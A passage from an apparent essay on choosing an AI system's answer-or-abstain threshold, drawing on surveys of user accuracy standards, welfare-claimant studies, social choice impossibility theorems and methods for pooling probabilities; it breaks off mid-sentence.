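People's standards can also depend on what they use a system for. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey that asked an online sample how important it was that their AI tools give accurate information. Of the 170 people who answered for both settings, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" at work and 8.8% said so for personal life. The shares who called it either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for personal life.

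The same people rated both work and personal life, so demographics can't account for the gap between the two sets of ratings. Twenty-nine people gave the top rating only to work, and three gave it only to personal life.

The survey sampled only 300 people, though, and some of its figures appear inconsistent. Besanson and Todeschini report that 14.0% of answers were missing for the work question and 14.3% for the personal one, which should have left at least 215 people with both answers, not 170. Their abstract and main text also give different test statistics for the main result, apparently because the one in the abstract comes from the broader comparison. The direction of the result is still plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

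Importance ratings don't measure people's answer thresholds, meaning how likely an answer must be to be right before they want the system to give it. Of two people who both call accuracy "extremely important", one might set the threshold at 80% and the other at 99%. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "accurate" meant. To learn how much thresholds differ between work and home, a survey would have to ask about answers with a stated chance of being right.

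In the same survey, about 34% of respondents said that losing their AI apps would significantly affect their personal life, and 15% said the same about their work. This is only indirect evidence of how much people mind an AI abstaining, since losing an app altogether is much worse than getting one "I don't know". Still, if people mind errors less at home and also miss the tool more there, both are reasons for a lower threshold at home.

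### The people who bear the errors

The clearest evidence that a correct average can misrepresent an important group comes from research on welfare benefits. Some agencies use AI to process claims faster, at the risk of wrongly rejecting more people. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the US and the UK how much accuracy they would give up for speed.

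The first study had 987 American participants, representative in age, sex and ethnicity, of whom 20% were claiming benefits. About half answered for themselves. This group read that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each of 36 combinations, they marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). On average, one week less waiting made up for 2.4 percentage points more false rejections.

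In a second study, 1,462 British participants accepted 5 points of extra errors for each week saved, more than the Americans did. This apparent national difference may be due to the waiting times in the questions. Public servants took four weeks in the British scenario and eight in the American one, so a week was a quarter of the wait for Britons and an eighth for Americans. Per 1% of waiting time saved, Americans accepted about 0.19 points of extra errors and Britons 0.20. A third study, which stated speed and errors as percentages to another American sample, also found about 0.2 points.

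Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the first study and 5.7 in the second. Individual opinions varied far more, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points in the British study when the AI program was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants. If opinions were about as spread out for the other combinations of speed and accuracy, being a claimant explains only about 1% of the variation.

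The gap still matters because claimants are the people the system wrongly rejects. Demographic weighting can't help them, since the American sample already had roughly the right proportions. With claimants at 20% of the sample, the overall average is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency using even a perfectly representative survey would therefore choose a setting that mostly reflects the views of people it doesn't directly affect.

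Could the majority speak for the minority? Dong and colleagues asked the remaining participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group.

| Study | How much less willing claimants were | Error of non-claimants predicting claimants | Error of claimants predicting non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no payment for accuracy | 5.9 | 6.4 too willing | 4.8 not willing enough |
| UK, payment for accuracy | 5.7 | 4.2 too willing | 0.9 not willing enough (not significant) |

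American non-claimants guessed that claimants' views were close to those of their own group, so they missed the difference between the two groups entirely. British non-claimants, who earned £0.03 for each prediction within five points of the truth, anticipated only about a quarter of the difference. Those who had claimed other benefits before, or who knew current claimants, were not detectably better at predicting it. Claimants in the British study predicted non-claimants' views almost exactly.

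The third study suggests that non-claimants overestimated how much speed mattered to claimants. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs, which let the researchers separate the weight people put on speed from the weight they put on errors. The two groups cared about errors to a similar degree, but claimants put only about half as much weight on speed as non-claimants did. Because this is a disagreement about values and all the error rates were stated, these studies provide little evidence about ambiguity. They do show that an agency has to ask claimants to find out what trade-off they would accept.

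Telling British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a human had no detectable effect on their preferences. Dong and colleagues' first two studies date from 2022, so opinions of AI may have changed since.

### Choosing as a group

A developer who wants one setting for many people could ask each person privately or have them decide together. Levati, Napel and Soraperra, in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, tested whether the choice of method changes the attitudes people express. They offered 447 students in Jena either a bet with a known 45% chance of winning €20 or a bet on the colour drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. Students counted as ambiguity averse if they avoided the urn both when they could bet on black and when they could bet on white.

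Each student chose once alone and once in a group of three whose members would all win or all lose. In some groups, a majority vote settled the bet. In others, the computer picked one member at random, whose choices counted for everyone. In the rest, it picked two members, each of whom settled one part of the bet. Students chose before they knew whether the computer would pick them.

Voting produced no net change in ambiguity aversion, as 13 students were averse only in the vote and 13 only when they chose alone. But when two members decided for all three, 30 students were averse only in the group and 5 only alone. When one member decided for all, the split was 21 to 12, which could be chance, although a regression on all the data did show an effect. In every treatment, most students (70% to 82%) showed the same attitude alone and in the group.

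Levati and colleagues suggest that people fear blame when they impose a choice on someone who had no say, and that a known 45% chance is easier to defend afterwards than an unknown one. They didn't measure fear of blame, and the explanation fits the data imperfectly, since a lone decision-maker has the most responsibility but showed the weaker effect. Even so, the experiment suggests that the way users are consulted could affect their answers. Panel members who know that their own answer might bind others could ask for a more cautious system than they would choose in an anonymous vote, although their private attitudes are the same.

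### A target for each context

These results suggest that a person's threshold depends on context, so it is more accurate to write it as t(c), where c includes the kind of question, what is at stake, who bears the consequences of an error, and whether the person is choosing alone. The same applies to α, which can differ between likely and unlikely events even for one person.

If a developer averages users' thresholds over contexts, the result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose users want a threshold of 0.9 at work and 0.6 at home. With equal numbers of questions from each, the average is 0.75, which is too low for work and too high for home. If the share of work questions rises to 80%, the average becomes 0.84, even though users' preferences haven't changed.

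The AI system is also part of the context, and it can change how willing people are to leave a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to an AI model's advice, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked questions the model couldn't answer correctly.

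| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

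The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest, but there was a steep drop in every experiment. The low starting point in experiment 2 may be due to participants rating their confidence after each answer, which could have encouraged them to guess. In experiments 2 to 4, people with access to AI but no payment for accuracy answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. So the advice led people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps.

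Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". This corresponds to an L of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. In experiment 2, paid participants with AI advice got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong, so they lost about 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1 cent per question. Someone who always said "I don't know" would have done better than the average participant in either group.

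Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation, that the advice changed people's beliefs, fits their data at least as well. Among paid participants in experiment 2, average confidence was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. A person who is 74% sure should answer if their threshold is 50%, so their threshold may not have moved at all. The researchers argue that accepting the advice wasn't sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that, and anyone who expected an AI model to be right more than half the time had good reason to answer. The researchers leave the mechanism open and note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses to the same extent.

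Either explanation is a problem for a developer who tunes a system to its users. If the developer had estimated people's tolerance for uncertainty in experiment 1b from how often they left a question open, people without AI would have seemed fairly cautious and people with AI almost reckless, even though they were assigned to groups at random. If the developer then lowered the system's threshold, users would see more answers and might leave even fewer questions open, which would seem to justify lowering it again. This loop is a conjecture, since no one in these experiments retuned a system, but it requires only the effect in the table and a developer who infers tolerance directly from behaviour.

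A developer could keep the system's fluency from inflating people's beliefs during the measurement by telling them the chance that an answer is right and asking for their threshold before they see it. This wouldn't remove the influence of months of earlier use. To detect that influence, the developer would need to measure the same people before they start using the system and again later, as the Dutch researchers did over several years with attitudes to the stock market.

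## Why unanimous choices do not settle the collective attitude

Even if a developer could measure every user's beliefs, values and attitude to uncertainty without error, they would still need a rule for combining them. The natural starting point is the Pareto principle, which requires following any preference that all users share. This is hard to dispute when outcomes are certain, because everyone knows what they are choosing. Under uncertainty, people can prefer the same option while expecting different things from it. Economists have proved that a group can't follow every shared preference and still choose consistently, unless its members are very alike or it ignores some of them.

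### Agreement when everyone accepts the odds

The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result in 1955. Assume that everyone accepts the same known probabilities, that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the group also ranks them by expected utility, using a utility function of its own. If the group follows the Pareto principle, its utility for any outcome must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

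u(group) = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + a constant,

where no weight θ is negative and at least one is positive.

If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The value the group puts on a gamble can therefore depend only on the individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two gambles offer them, and the same is true of the group's. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property for every pair of gambles and every coin, fair or biased. The weights cannot be negative, because the group would then reject something that one person wants and nobody else minds.

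When the odds are known, then, a developer can combine Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences into a single set, with one penalty for error and one answer threshold. The weight given to each user determines where that threshold falls between 0.50 and 0.90. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) note in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that Harsanyi saw his theorem as a strong argument for utilitarianism. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't determine which threshold a developer should use.

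### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's result depends on everyone accepting the same probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, analyzed the case where people's probabilities differ.

Suppose Eva thinks an event is 90% likely and Farid thinks it is 10% likely. A policy would give Eva +1 if the event occurs and −1 if it doesn't, and would give Farid the reverse. It would also subtract 0.1 from each person's payoff.

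| | If the event occurs | If it doesn't | What the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva (90%) | +0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = +0.7 |
| Farid (10%) | −1.1 | +0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = +0.7 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | |

Both people want the policy, but it lowers their total welfare by 0.2 whether or not the event occurs. A planner who adds up their utilities with equal weights therefore has to reject it, whatever the planner believes about the event.

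The problem remains if the planner weights people unequally. If the planner counts Eva's utility twice, we can double Farid's stakes to ±2 and leave the costs alone. Eva still expects 0.7 and Farid now expects 1.5, but the weighted total is −0.3 whether or not the event occurs. The disagreement can also be less extreme. If Eva's probability is 80% and Farid's is 60%, let Eva win 3 from Farid if the event occurs and pay him 7 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 1, but the bet only transfers utility between them, so any small fee guarantees a total loss. The same construction works for any gap between their beliefs.

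A planner can satisfy the Pareto principle only by giving positive weight to people who all have the same beliefs and adopting those beliefs. If no two people have the same beliefs, only one person can have positive weight, and the group's ranking of options is that person's ranking.

Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Eva and Farid differ in what they believe and in what they stand to gain, and the two differences cancel out. If they came to share a belief about the event, whatever that belief was, at least one of them would stop supporting the policy.

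The same thing can happen with an answer threshold. Suppose Ana thinks the answer about the cough medicine is 60% likely to be right, and Chloe thinks it is 95% likely. Ana's threshold is 50% and Chloe's is 90%, so both want the answer. If they settled on the average of their beliefs, 77.5%, Ana would still want it but Chloe wouldn't. If a right answer counts as 1 for each of them, and a wrong answer as −1 for Ana and −9 for Chloe, the answer would then be worth 0.55 to Ana and −1.25 to Chloe, a total of −0.70. An AI developer can check how often answers of this kind are right and tell both of them, a remedy that politicians often lack.

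### Agreement on beliefs is not enough

Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud proved in 2008 that the impossibility holds even among people with identical beliefs, if some of them are sensitive to ambiguity and their values differ. Good evidence may therefore not solve the problem, even if it brings everyone's beliefs into agreement.

Danan and colleagues illustrate this with a country that has a fishing industry and an environmental technology sector. If the sea warms by 3 degrees or more, predators will wipe out the fish. The technology sector can build an expensive defence that would protect the catch in that case but reduce it if the sea warms by less. The technology sector expects a rise of only 2 degrees but wants the contract. The fishing industry wants the defence because it expects a rise of at least 4 degrees. Their agreement is again spurious unanimity,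 because the fishing industry would oppose the defence if it shared the technology sector's forecast.

Now suppose both sectors have the same set of priors, which allows for rises from 2 to 4 degrees, and both judge each option by its worst case (α = 1 in the Hurwicz rule). Without the defence, the fishing industry could lose all its fish, so it still wants the defence, as does the technology sector. The two now agree on both the choice and the beliefs. But the fishing industry supports the defence only as a hedge, or protection against the cases it fears. If a treaty let its boats use a neighbour's safe waters after a large rise, it would no longer need the hedge and would withdraw its support. Danan and colleagues call this spurious hedging.

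The story isn't entirely convincing. An industry that might lose all its fish has a good reason to want protection, and the treaty would change the minds of many people who are indifferent to ambiguity, because it changes what they stand to lose. A numerical example, adapted from the same paper, shows the conflict more clearly.

Suppose an AI developer can release an update that will improve either medical answers or legal answers, but nobody knows which. The improvement is worth 1 to a doctor if it is medical and 1 to a lawyer if it is legal. Both think the probability of a medical improvement could be anything from 25% to 75%. The developer could instead release an update that is certain to be worth 0.45 to each.

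The doctor and the lawyer each judge an update by its worst case. The uncertain update is worth only 0.25 to each of them in that case, so both prefer the safer one. But their utilities from the uncertain update add up to 1 however it turns out, compared with 0.90 for the safer one. No belief or attitude to ambiguity could therefore justify the safer choice for a planner who adds up utilities.

The conflict doesn't require extreme caution. Under the Hurwicz rule, each user values the uncertain update at

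0.25α + 0.75(1 − α) = 0.75 − 0.5α.

With an α of 0.56, roughly the average in the Dutch panel study, each user would value the uncertain update at 0.47. Both would then prefer a certain 0.48 each, although that lowers the total to 0.96. If their α were 0.4, they would value the uncertain update at 0.55 and would both turn down a certain 0.5 each, even if the uncertain update's outcomes were 0.04 lower for each of them. The conflict disappears only when α is exactly one half. For the types of preference that Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud studied, a group that gives weight to two or more people can satisfy the Pareto principle only if all of those people are neutral towards ambiguity. In the Dutch study, that condition would exclude at least the half of the sample that clearly disliked or mildly preferred unknown odds.

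The doctor and the lawyer may not be making a mistake that a planner should correct. Both prefer the certain 0.45, nobody else is affected, and the safer update treats them equally. Danan and colleagues claim only that the Pareto principle is "less compelling" in such cases. The answer depends largely on what ambiguity aversion is. If unknown odds distress people, that distress is a harm that belongs in their utilities, and counting it might give the safer update the higher total. If ambiguity aversion is only a rule people use to choose, the group gives up 0.1 of total benefit to remove uncertainty about who will benefit, even though the total was already certain.

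### More cautious people, a less cautious group

Risk attitudes are hard to combine even when everyone knows the odds. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) adds to Harsanyi's assumptions the requirement that if every individual becomes more risk-averse, the group must too.

A weighted sum of people's utilities can change its ranking of riskless options when only their attitudes to risk change. Suppose two people care only about their own money, and at first each values an amount x at exactly x. With equal weights, the group prefers giving 16 to one person and 0 to the other over giving 6 to each, since 16 is more than 12. Then both become more risk-averse and value x at its square root. The unequal division is now worth √16 + √0 = 4, and the equal one is worth 2 × √6, or about 4.9, so the group now prefers the equal division, even though neither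 option involves risk.

The group can now also accept gambles that it used to refuse. Take a coin toss that gives both people 4 or both people 8. The group originally valued the toss at 12 and preferred the certain but unequal division, worth 16. With the square roots, the toss is worth about 4.8 and the unequal division only 4, so the group prefers to gamble. Its members' greater risk aversion has made the group more averse to inequality, which here outweighs any added caution about risk.

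Hayashi proves that a group can meet both demands only by copying one person's attitude to risk. Which person it copies can depend on how people rank outcomes that are certain, but if those rankings stay the same, changes in anyone else's attitude to risk have no effect. To avoid this, he suggests that a group could let people's attitudes to risk influence how it divides things even when nothing is uncertain. Or it could stop treating attitudes to risk as a matter of taste for which each person is responsible, which would give their unanimous choices less authority. He also suggests that expected utility may be at fault, because it forces a group's aversion to risk and its aversion to inequality to go together.

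This problem does not arise when the group only has to set a single answer threshold. Hayashi's proof concerns goods that can be divided between people in many ways, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If the group's threshold is an average of theirs with fixed positive weights, the group makes the same choice as its members whenever they all agree at known odds, and its threshold rises whenever all three of theirs rise. The problem returns when some people benefit from a system's answers and others are harmed by its errors.

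### Following fewer agreements

Most economists who work on these impossibilities keep the group's choices consistent and let the group disregard some agreements among its members. Pivato and Tchouante describe the opposite approach, developed by Yves Sprumont. It keeps the full Pareto principle, but the group's choices no longer fit any single combination of probabilities and utilities. An AI system built this way might have no stable weighting of errors that a developer could state or test.

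The first restricted principle, from Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler in 2004, applies the Pareto principle only to options whose results depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. This blocks the bet between Eva and Farid, and it implies that the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. It doesn't resolve the case of the doctor and the lawyer, because they already have the same beliefs.

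Danan and colleagues propose that in cases like this, the planner should follow only unambiguous agreements. A person unambiguously prefers one option to another if it has the higher expected utility on every prior in their set. The doctor's preference for the safer update is not unambiguous, because the uncertain update would be better if the probability of a medical improvement were 75%. The planner can therefore choose the uncertain update without violating the principle.

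Under this rule, the group can regard a prior as possible only if every person with positive weight does too. Suppose a choice affects only Ana. Everyone else is indifferent, so the group must follow her preference whenever it is unambiguous. If the group regarded as possible a prior that Ana had ruled out, she would be sure about some choices of this kind while the group was not. The group's set of priors must therefore lie inside Ana's and, for the same reason, inside that of everyone else with positive weight.

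So the rule works only if everyone shares at least one prior, and it gives a lot of power to people who are very sure of their estimates. Suppose Ana thinks an answer has a 55% to 85% chance of being right, Ben thinks 40% to 70%, and Chloe is certain that the chance is exactly 60%. The group must then adopt 60%, however little evidence Chloe has. If she is instead certain that it is 90%, no number fits all three estimates, and the group has to ignore at least one person's.

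A weaker principle from Danan and colleagues avoids this by requiring the group to follow unambiguous agreements only when everyone ranks the relevant outcomes, and gambles on those outcomes, in the same way. A group can always satisfy this principle, because the group's priors need only be ones that its members regard as possible, or mixtures of these. But the principle rules out very little. People with wide ranges of probabilities could adopt a single probability as a group, and people who are each certain of a different probability could adopt the whole range those probabilities span.

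### Almost agreeing is not enough

A set of priors treats every probability as either possible or impossible. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for degrees of plausibility. Each prior p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the priors a person finds most plausible and larger for the others. The person judges option f at least as good as option g if

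expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

for every p. A far-fetched prior has a large penalty, so it rarely prevents a judgement.

This makes the condition for including everyone stricter, even though two people with slightly different views are now almost alike. If the group follows the Pareto principle and gives everyone positive weight, there must be a prior that all of them find most plausible. Ana and Ben might both consider anything from 40% to 80% possible. But if Ana finds 60% the single most plausible figure and Ben finds 61% the most plausible, the group has to ignore either Ana or Ben.

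Even when people share a best estimate, the group can violate their unanimous judgement. In Nakamura's example, this happens to two people with identical preferences because the group's penalties are half the size of theirs. He leaves open whether some reasonable restriction of the Pareto principle would make it possible to include everyone again. The restriction to shared rankings of outcomes doesn't apply straightforwardly here, because the size of a penalty is meaningful only relative to a particular utility scale.

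Discussion might bring people closer together, narrowing a gap of 30 percentage points to one, but the theorem requires the gap to be zero.

### When people reserve judgement

People with several priors often can't say which of two options is better. The usual Pareto principle makes no use of this hesitation. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) propose a counterpart that does: if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either.

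Kurata and Nakamura illustrate the difficulty with two politicians who are considering a reform. The status quo gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives one politician 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and it gives her colleague the reverse. Both think the probability of each state is between 20% and 80%. The reform's expected utility for each therefore ranges from −50 to +10, and neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. Under the new principle, the group can't say so either. But the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in both states, so a group that adds up utilities with equal weights must prefer the status quo. They prove that, in general, only one person's values can count unless everyone who counts has the same single prior. This holds even if they all share the same range of probabilities.

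As before, applying the principle only where people rank the outcomes the same way removes the impossibility. For every way of choosing one prior from each person's set, the group's set must then include at least one weighted average of the chosen priors. The group therefore cannot discard a prior that everyone finds plausible, as it can under the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues.

To compare the principles, suppose Ana thinks an answer is 55% to 85% likely to be right and Ben thinks it is 40% to 70% likely.

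| Principle | Collective probabilities it allows |
|---|---|
| Follow unambiguous agreements | Any range, or single number, within 55%–70% |
| Follow unambiguous agreements only where outcomes are ranked alike | Any range, or single number, within 40%–85% |
| Respect reserved judgement only where outcomes are ranked alike | Any range that includes all of 55%–70% |
| Pareto principle with degrees of plausibility, if Ana's best estimate is 70% and Ben's is 55% | None, unless the group ignores Ana or Ben |

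The middle two principles are compatible, and together they require a range that contains 55%–70% and lies within 40%–85%. Such a range may leave the group undecided about whether to answer. An AI system has to either answer or abstain, so it needs a further rule, such as the Hurwicz rule. That rule requires choosing α, which again means choosing the group's attitude to ambiguity.

People may also be unsure of their own thresholds. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a similar result for people who have a set of possible utility functions, this time with known probabilities. Suppose Ana's threshold could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and Ben's anything from 0.7 to 0.8. For each pair of thresholds they might have, the group must keep one that lies between the two. A single threshold of 0.65 does this for every pair. If Ana's range were 0.4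 to 0.8 and Ben's 0.7 to 0.9, no single threshold would work, because the group would need 0.7 if both thresholds were 0.7, and 0.8 if both were 0.8. A developer who treats each survey answer as an exact threshold would miss the difference between these two cases.

### A cautious planner can still pick one person

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who accepts the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues, which allows many collective beliefs, but worries that everyone's beliefs may be wrong. Under the paper's criterion, the planner always adopts one individual's belief and never a blend, even though averaging might seem to protect against any one person's mistakes.

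This result depends partly on the criterion, under which a mixture of two models is a statistical artefact with less evidence behind it than either model alone. Someone who thought averages of forecasts were often better than the forecasts themselves would reject that assumption and therefore the result. Still, a developer who asks for a system that is "robust" to mistaken users may be unknowingly asking for one that takes only one user into account. Mudekereza finds that blending becomes possible again when people have different values, share some priors, and have sets of priors with a particular shape.

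### Leaving the attitude open

Pivato and Tchouante try not to let one principle determine everything. They rely on events whose probabilities people agree on almost regardless of their other beliefs. Two forecasters may disagree completely about tomorrow's temperature, but both will put the chance that its fourth decimal digit is even at about 50%. For later digits, their probabilities will usually be closer still to 50%.

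One theorem applies the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, in the limit where agreement is complete. These events replace the known odds in Harsanyi's theorem, and the conclusion is the same, that the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result covers people who maximize expected utility, many who weigh best and worst cases by the Hurwicz rule, and others who assign probabilities to the priors themselves. It does not restrict the group's beliefs or its attitude to ambiguity. Two groups with the same utilities could both satisfy the principle even if one had the lowest possible α, the Hurwicz weight between best and worst cases, and the other had the highest.

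Pivato and Tchouante consider this an advantage. They treat the group's values as a question of ethics, its beliefs as one of knowledge, and its attitude to ambiguity as one of prudence, so they see no reason why one theorem should answer all three. This division supports keeping reported probabilities separate from answer thresholds, but it is less satisfying about ambiguity. If Ellsberg was right that people can reflect carefully and still differ in how they treat unknown odds, prudence alone may not single out one attitude, and users' own attitudes seem relevant to the choice. The 2014 paper by Danan and colleagues includes a separate condition that ties the group's α to its members' α values.

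### What separate users change

The impossibility theorems concern a group that needs one ranking of every conceivable option, but an AI system that serves separate users often needs much less.

Nakamura's work helps to show that the trouble comes from giving the group a single set of beliefs. He replaces the Pareto principle with two weaker demands. The group must follow unanimous preferences between certain outcomes, and it must follow each person's preferences on choices that affect only that person, such as the colour of a shirt. These demands still require people to share a most plausible prior if everyone is to count, because the group must reason from Ana's beliefs when only Ana is affected and from Ben's when only Ben is. A system that can apply different settings for each user doesn't face this constraint, since it can use Ana's threshold and α for Ana's questions and Ben's for Ben's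 without fitting them into a single collective ranking.

Spurious unanimity is also less harmful among separate users. The policy for Eva and Farid wasted welfare because each one's gain was the other's loss, whereas Chloe usually loses nothing when Ana gets an answer she wanted. If Ana wanted it because of a mistaken belief, she may be worse off, but the remedy is to give her better information.

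What if there has to be one setting for everyone? A developer who only needs to decide between answering and abstaining can still respect every unanimous choice. Suppose all users accept that the probability of a right answer lies between p(low) and p(high). Under the Hurwicz rule, a user with threshold t and ambiguity weight α wants the answer if

p(high) − α × (p(high) − p(low)) > t.

If this holds for every user, it also holds for the average α and the average t, as long as both averages use the same weights. The same is true when every user wants the system to abstain. So a system tuned to these averages never goes against users who all agree on whether it should answer, however much their attitudes differ. This doesn't contradict Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, because a choice between answering and abstaining never includes the kind of hedge that the doctor and the lawyer agreed on. The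 result does require users to accept the same range, and, like Harsanyi's theorem, it doesn't determine the weights.

A simple system may also fail to meet the assumption that each person has a preference between some two gambles that everyone else is indifferent between. Ana and Chloe meet it. Chloe is indifferent between no answer and an answer with a 90% chance of being right, while Ana strictly prefers the answer, and a similar pair matters only to Chloe. But if the only possible outcomes are a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, three users can't all meet it. Any two gambles that leave both Ben and Chloe indifferent must be the same gamble, so no pair can matter only to Ana. More topics and more kinds of error add outcomes, which makes the assumption plausible again.

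A developer who has to choose between updates that help different groups needs something much closer to a full collective ranking, and so does an agency whose system decides other people's benefit claims. The theorems largely apply in both cases, and unanimous preferences alone won't settle how cautious the system should be.

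## Combining people's probabilities into one reported confidence

A developer can average users' attitudes without overriding any unanimous choice, but only if the users accept the same probabilities. Users often disagree about probabilities, and so do the experts and annotators whose judgements an AI system learns from. Suppose a pharmacist thinks it 50% likely that the cough medicine is safe with the other drug, and a doctor thinks it 90% likely. To report a single confidence, the system needs a rule for combining the two numbers, a step statisticians call pooling.

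### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the pharmacist and the doctor get 70%.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, it is easier to work with the odds, p/(1 − p). The pooled odds are

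odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂.

The pharmacist's odds are 1 and the doctor's are 9. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(1 × 9) = 3, which is a probability of 75%.

The logarithmic pool gives a lot of influence to people who are certain. If the doctor were 100% sure, it would return 100%, while the linear pool would return 75%. But the logarithmic pool handles new evidence better, because it gives the same result whether the experts update before or after pooling. Suppose a trial doubles everyone's odds that the medicine is safe. The pharmacist's odds become 2 and the doctor's 18, so the pooled odds are √36 = 6, double the old figure. With the linear pool, the order changes the result. Averaging the experts' updated probabilities gives 80.7%, while updating the old average of 70% gives 82.4%.

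The linear pool does better than the logarithmic pool when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose both experts think the medicine is 50% likely to be safe. The doctor gives mild and serious harm 25% each, while the pharmacist gives them 49% and 1%. The linear pool keeps "safe" at 50%. The logarithmic pool raises it to 56%, because the experts' disagreement about the kind of harm lowers the pooled probability of harm.

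The usual way to combine people's probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted average, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). The restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also requires it. But averaging has a flaw that matters for any system that reports its confidence.

### How averaging spoils calibrated forecasts

Suppose an event depends on two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The probability of the event is

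0.5 + 0.25(s₁ + s₂).

One forecaster sees only s₁ and the other sees only s₂. When the first sees +1, the event's probability is either 1 or 0.5, depending on the signal she can't see, so she forecasts 75%. When she sees −1, she forecasts 25%. The second forecaster does the same with s₂. The average of their forecasts is miscalibrated even though each forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

| The two forecasts | Share of cases | Average forecast | How often the event happens |
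|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 1/4 | 75% | 100% |
| 75% and 25% | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% and 25% | 1/4 | 25% | 0% |

When both forecasters say 75%, each has a separate reason to expect the event, and together the two reasons make it certain. Averaging still gives 75%, as if the second reason repeated the first. The logarithmic pool gives the same three numbers as averaging here, so it doesn't help.

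A system that reported the average would never reach Chloe's threshold of 90%, so she would never get an answer, even though the system could have been certain in half of all cases.

The same problem arises beyond this example. *Combining Predictive Distributions* credits Stephen Hora with proving in 2004 that any genuine mixture of two calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated when each forecast gives a whole probability curve for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. For yes-or-no events, the paper credits Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera in 1995, and Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting in 2010, with showing that an average giving positive weight to both forecasts generally can't be what someone who knew both should believe.

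Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by moving it away from 50%. They pass it through the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), the curve changes nothing when both parameters are 1, and equal parameters above 1 raise averages over 50% and lower those under it. With both at 2, the curve is 3x² − 2x³, which turns 75% into 84% and 25% into 16%, and larger equal values move the averages further.

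How far to move the average depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If both forecasters in the example saw s₁, they would always agree and would still be calibrated. When both said 75%, the event would happen 75% of the time, so moving the average would make it less accurate. In the original example, the same two forecasts should be combined into 100%. Choosing between 75% and 100% therefore requires either knowing how much the information overlaps or checking past forecasts against what happened.

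Forecasters generally choose the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most likely, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that these parameters have to come from training data. This works for rain, and it could work for questions about cough medicines if someone recorded which answers turned out right. When the question is whether a joke is offensive, the only data may be more opinions, so this method doesn't work.

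### What an average hides

Suppose two groups of ten people judge whether a joke is offensive. In the first group, everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. In the second, five people are sure it is offensive and five are sure it isn't. The average probability is 50% in both groups.

Entropy can tell the groups apart. It measures how uncertain a probability distribution is, and for a set of answers with probabilities p it equals −Σ p log₂ p. An even chance between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. For any group of people,

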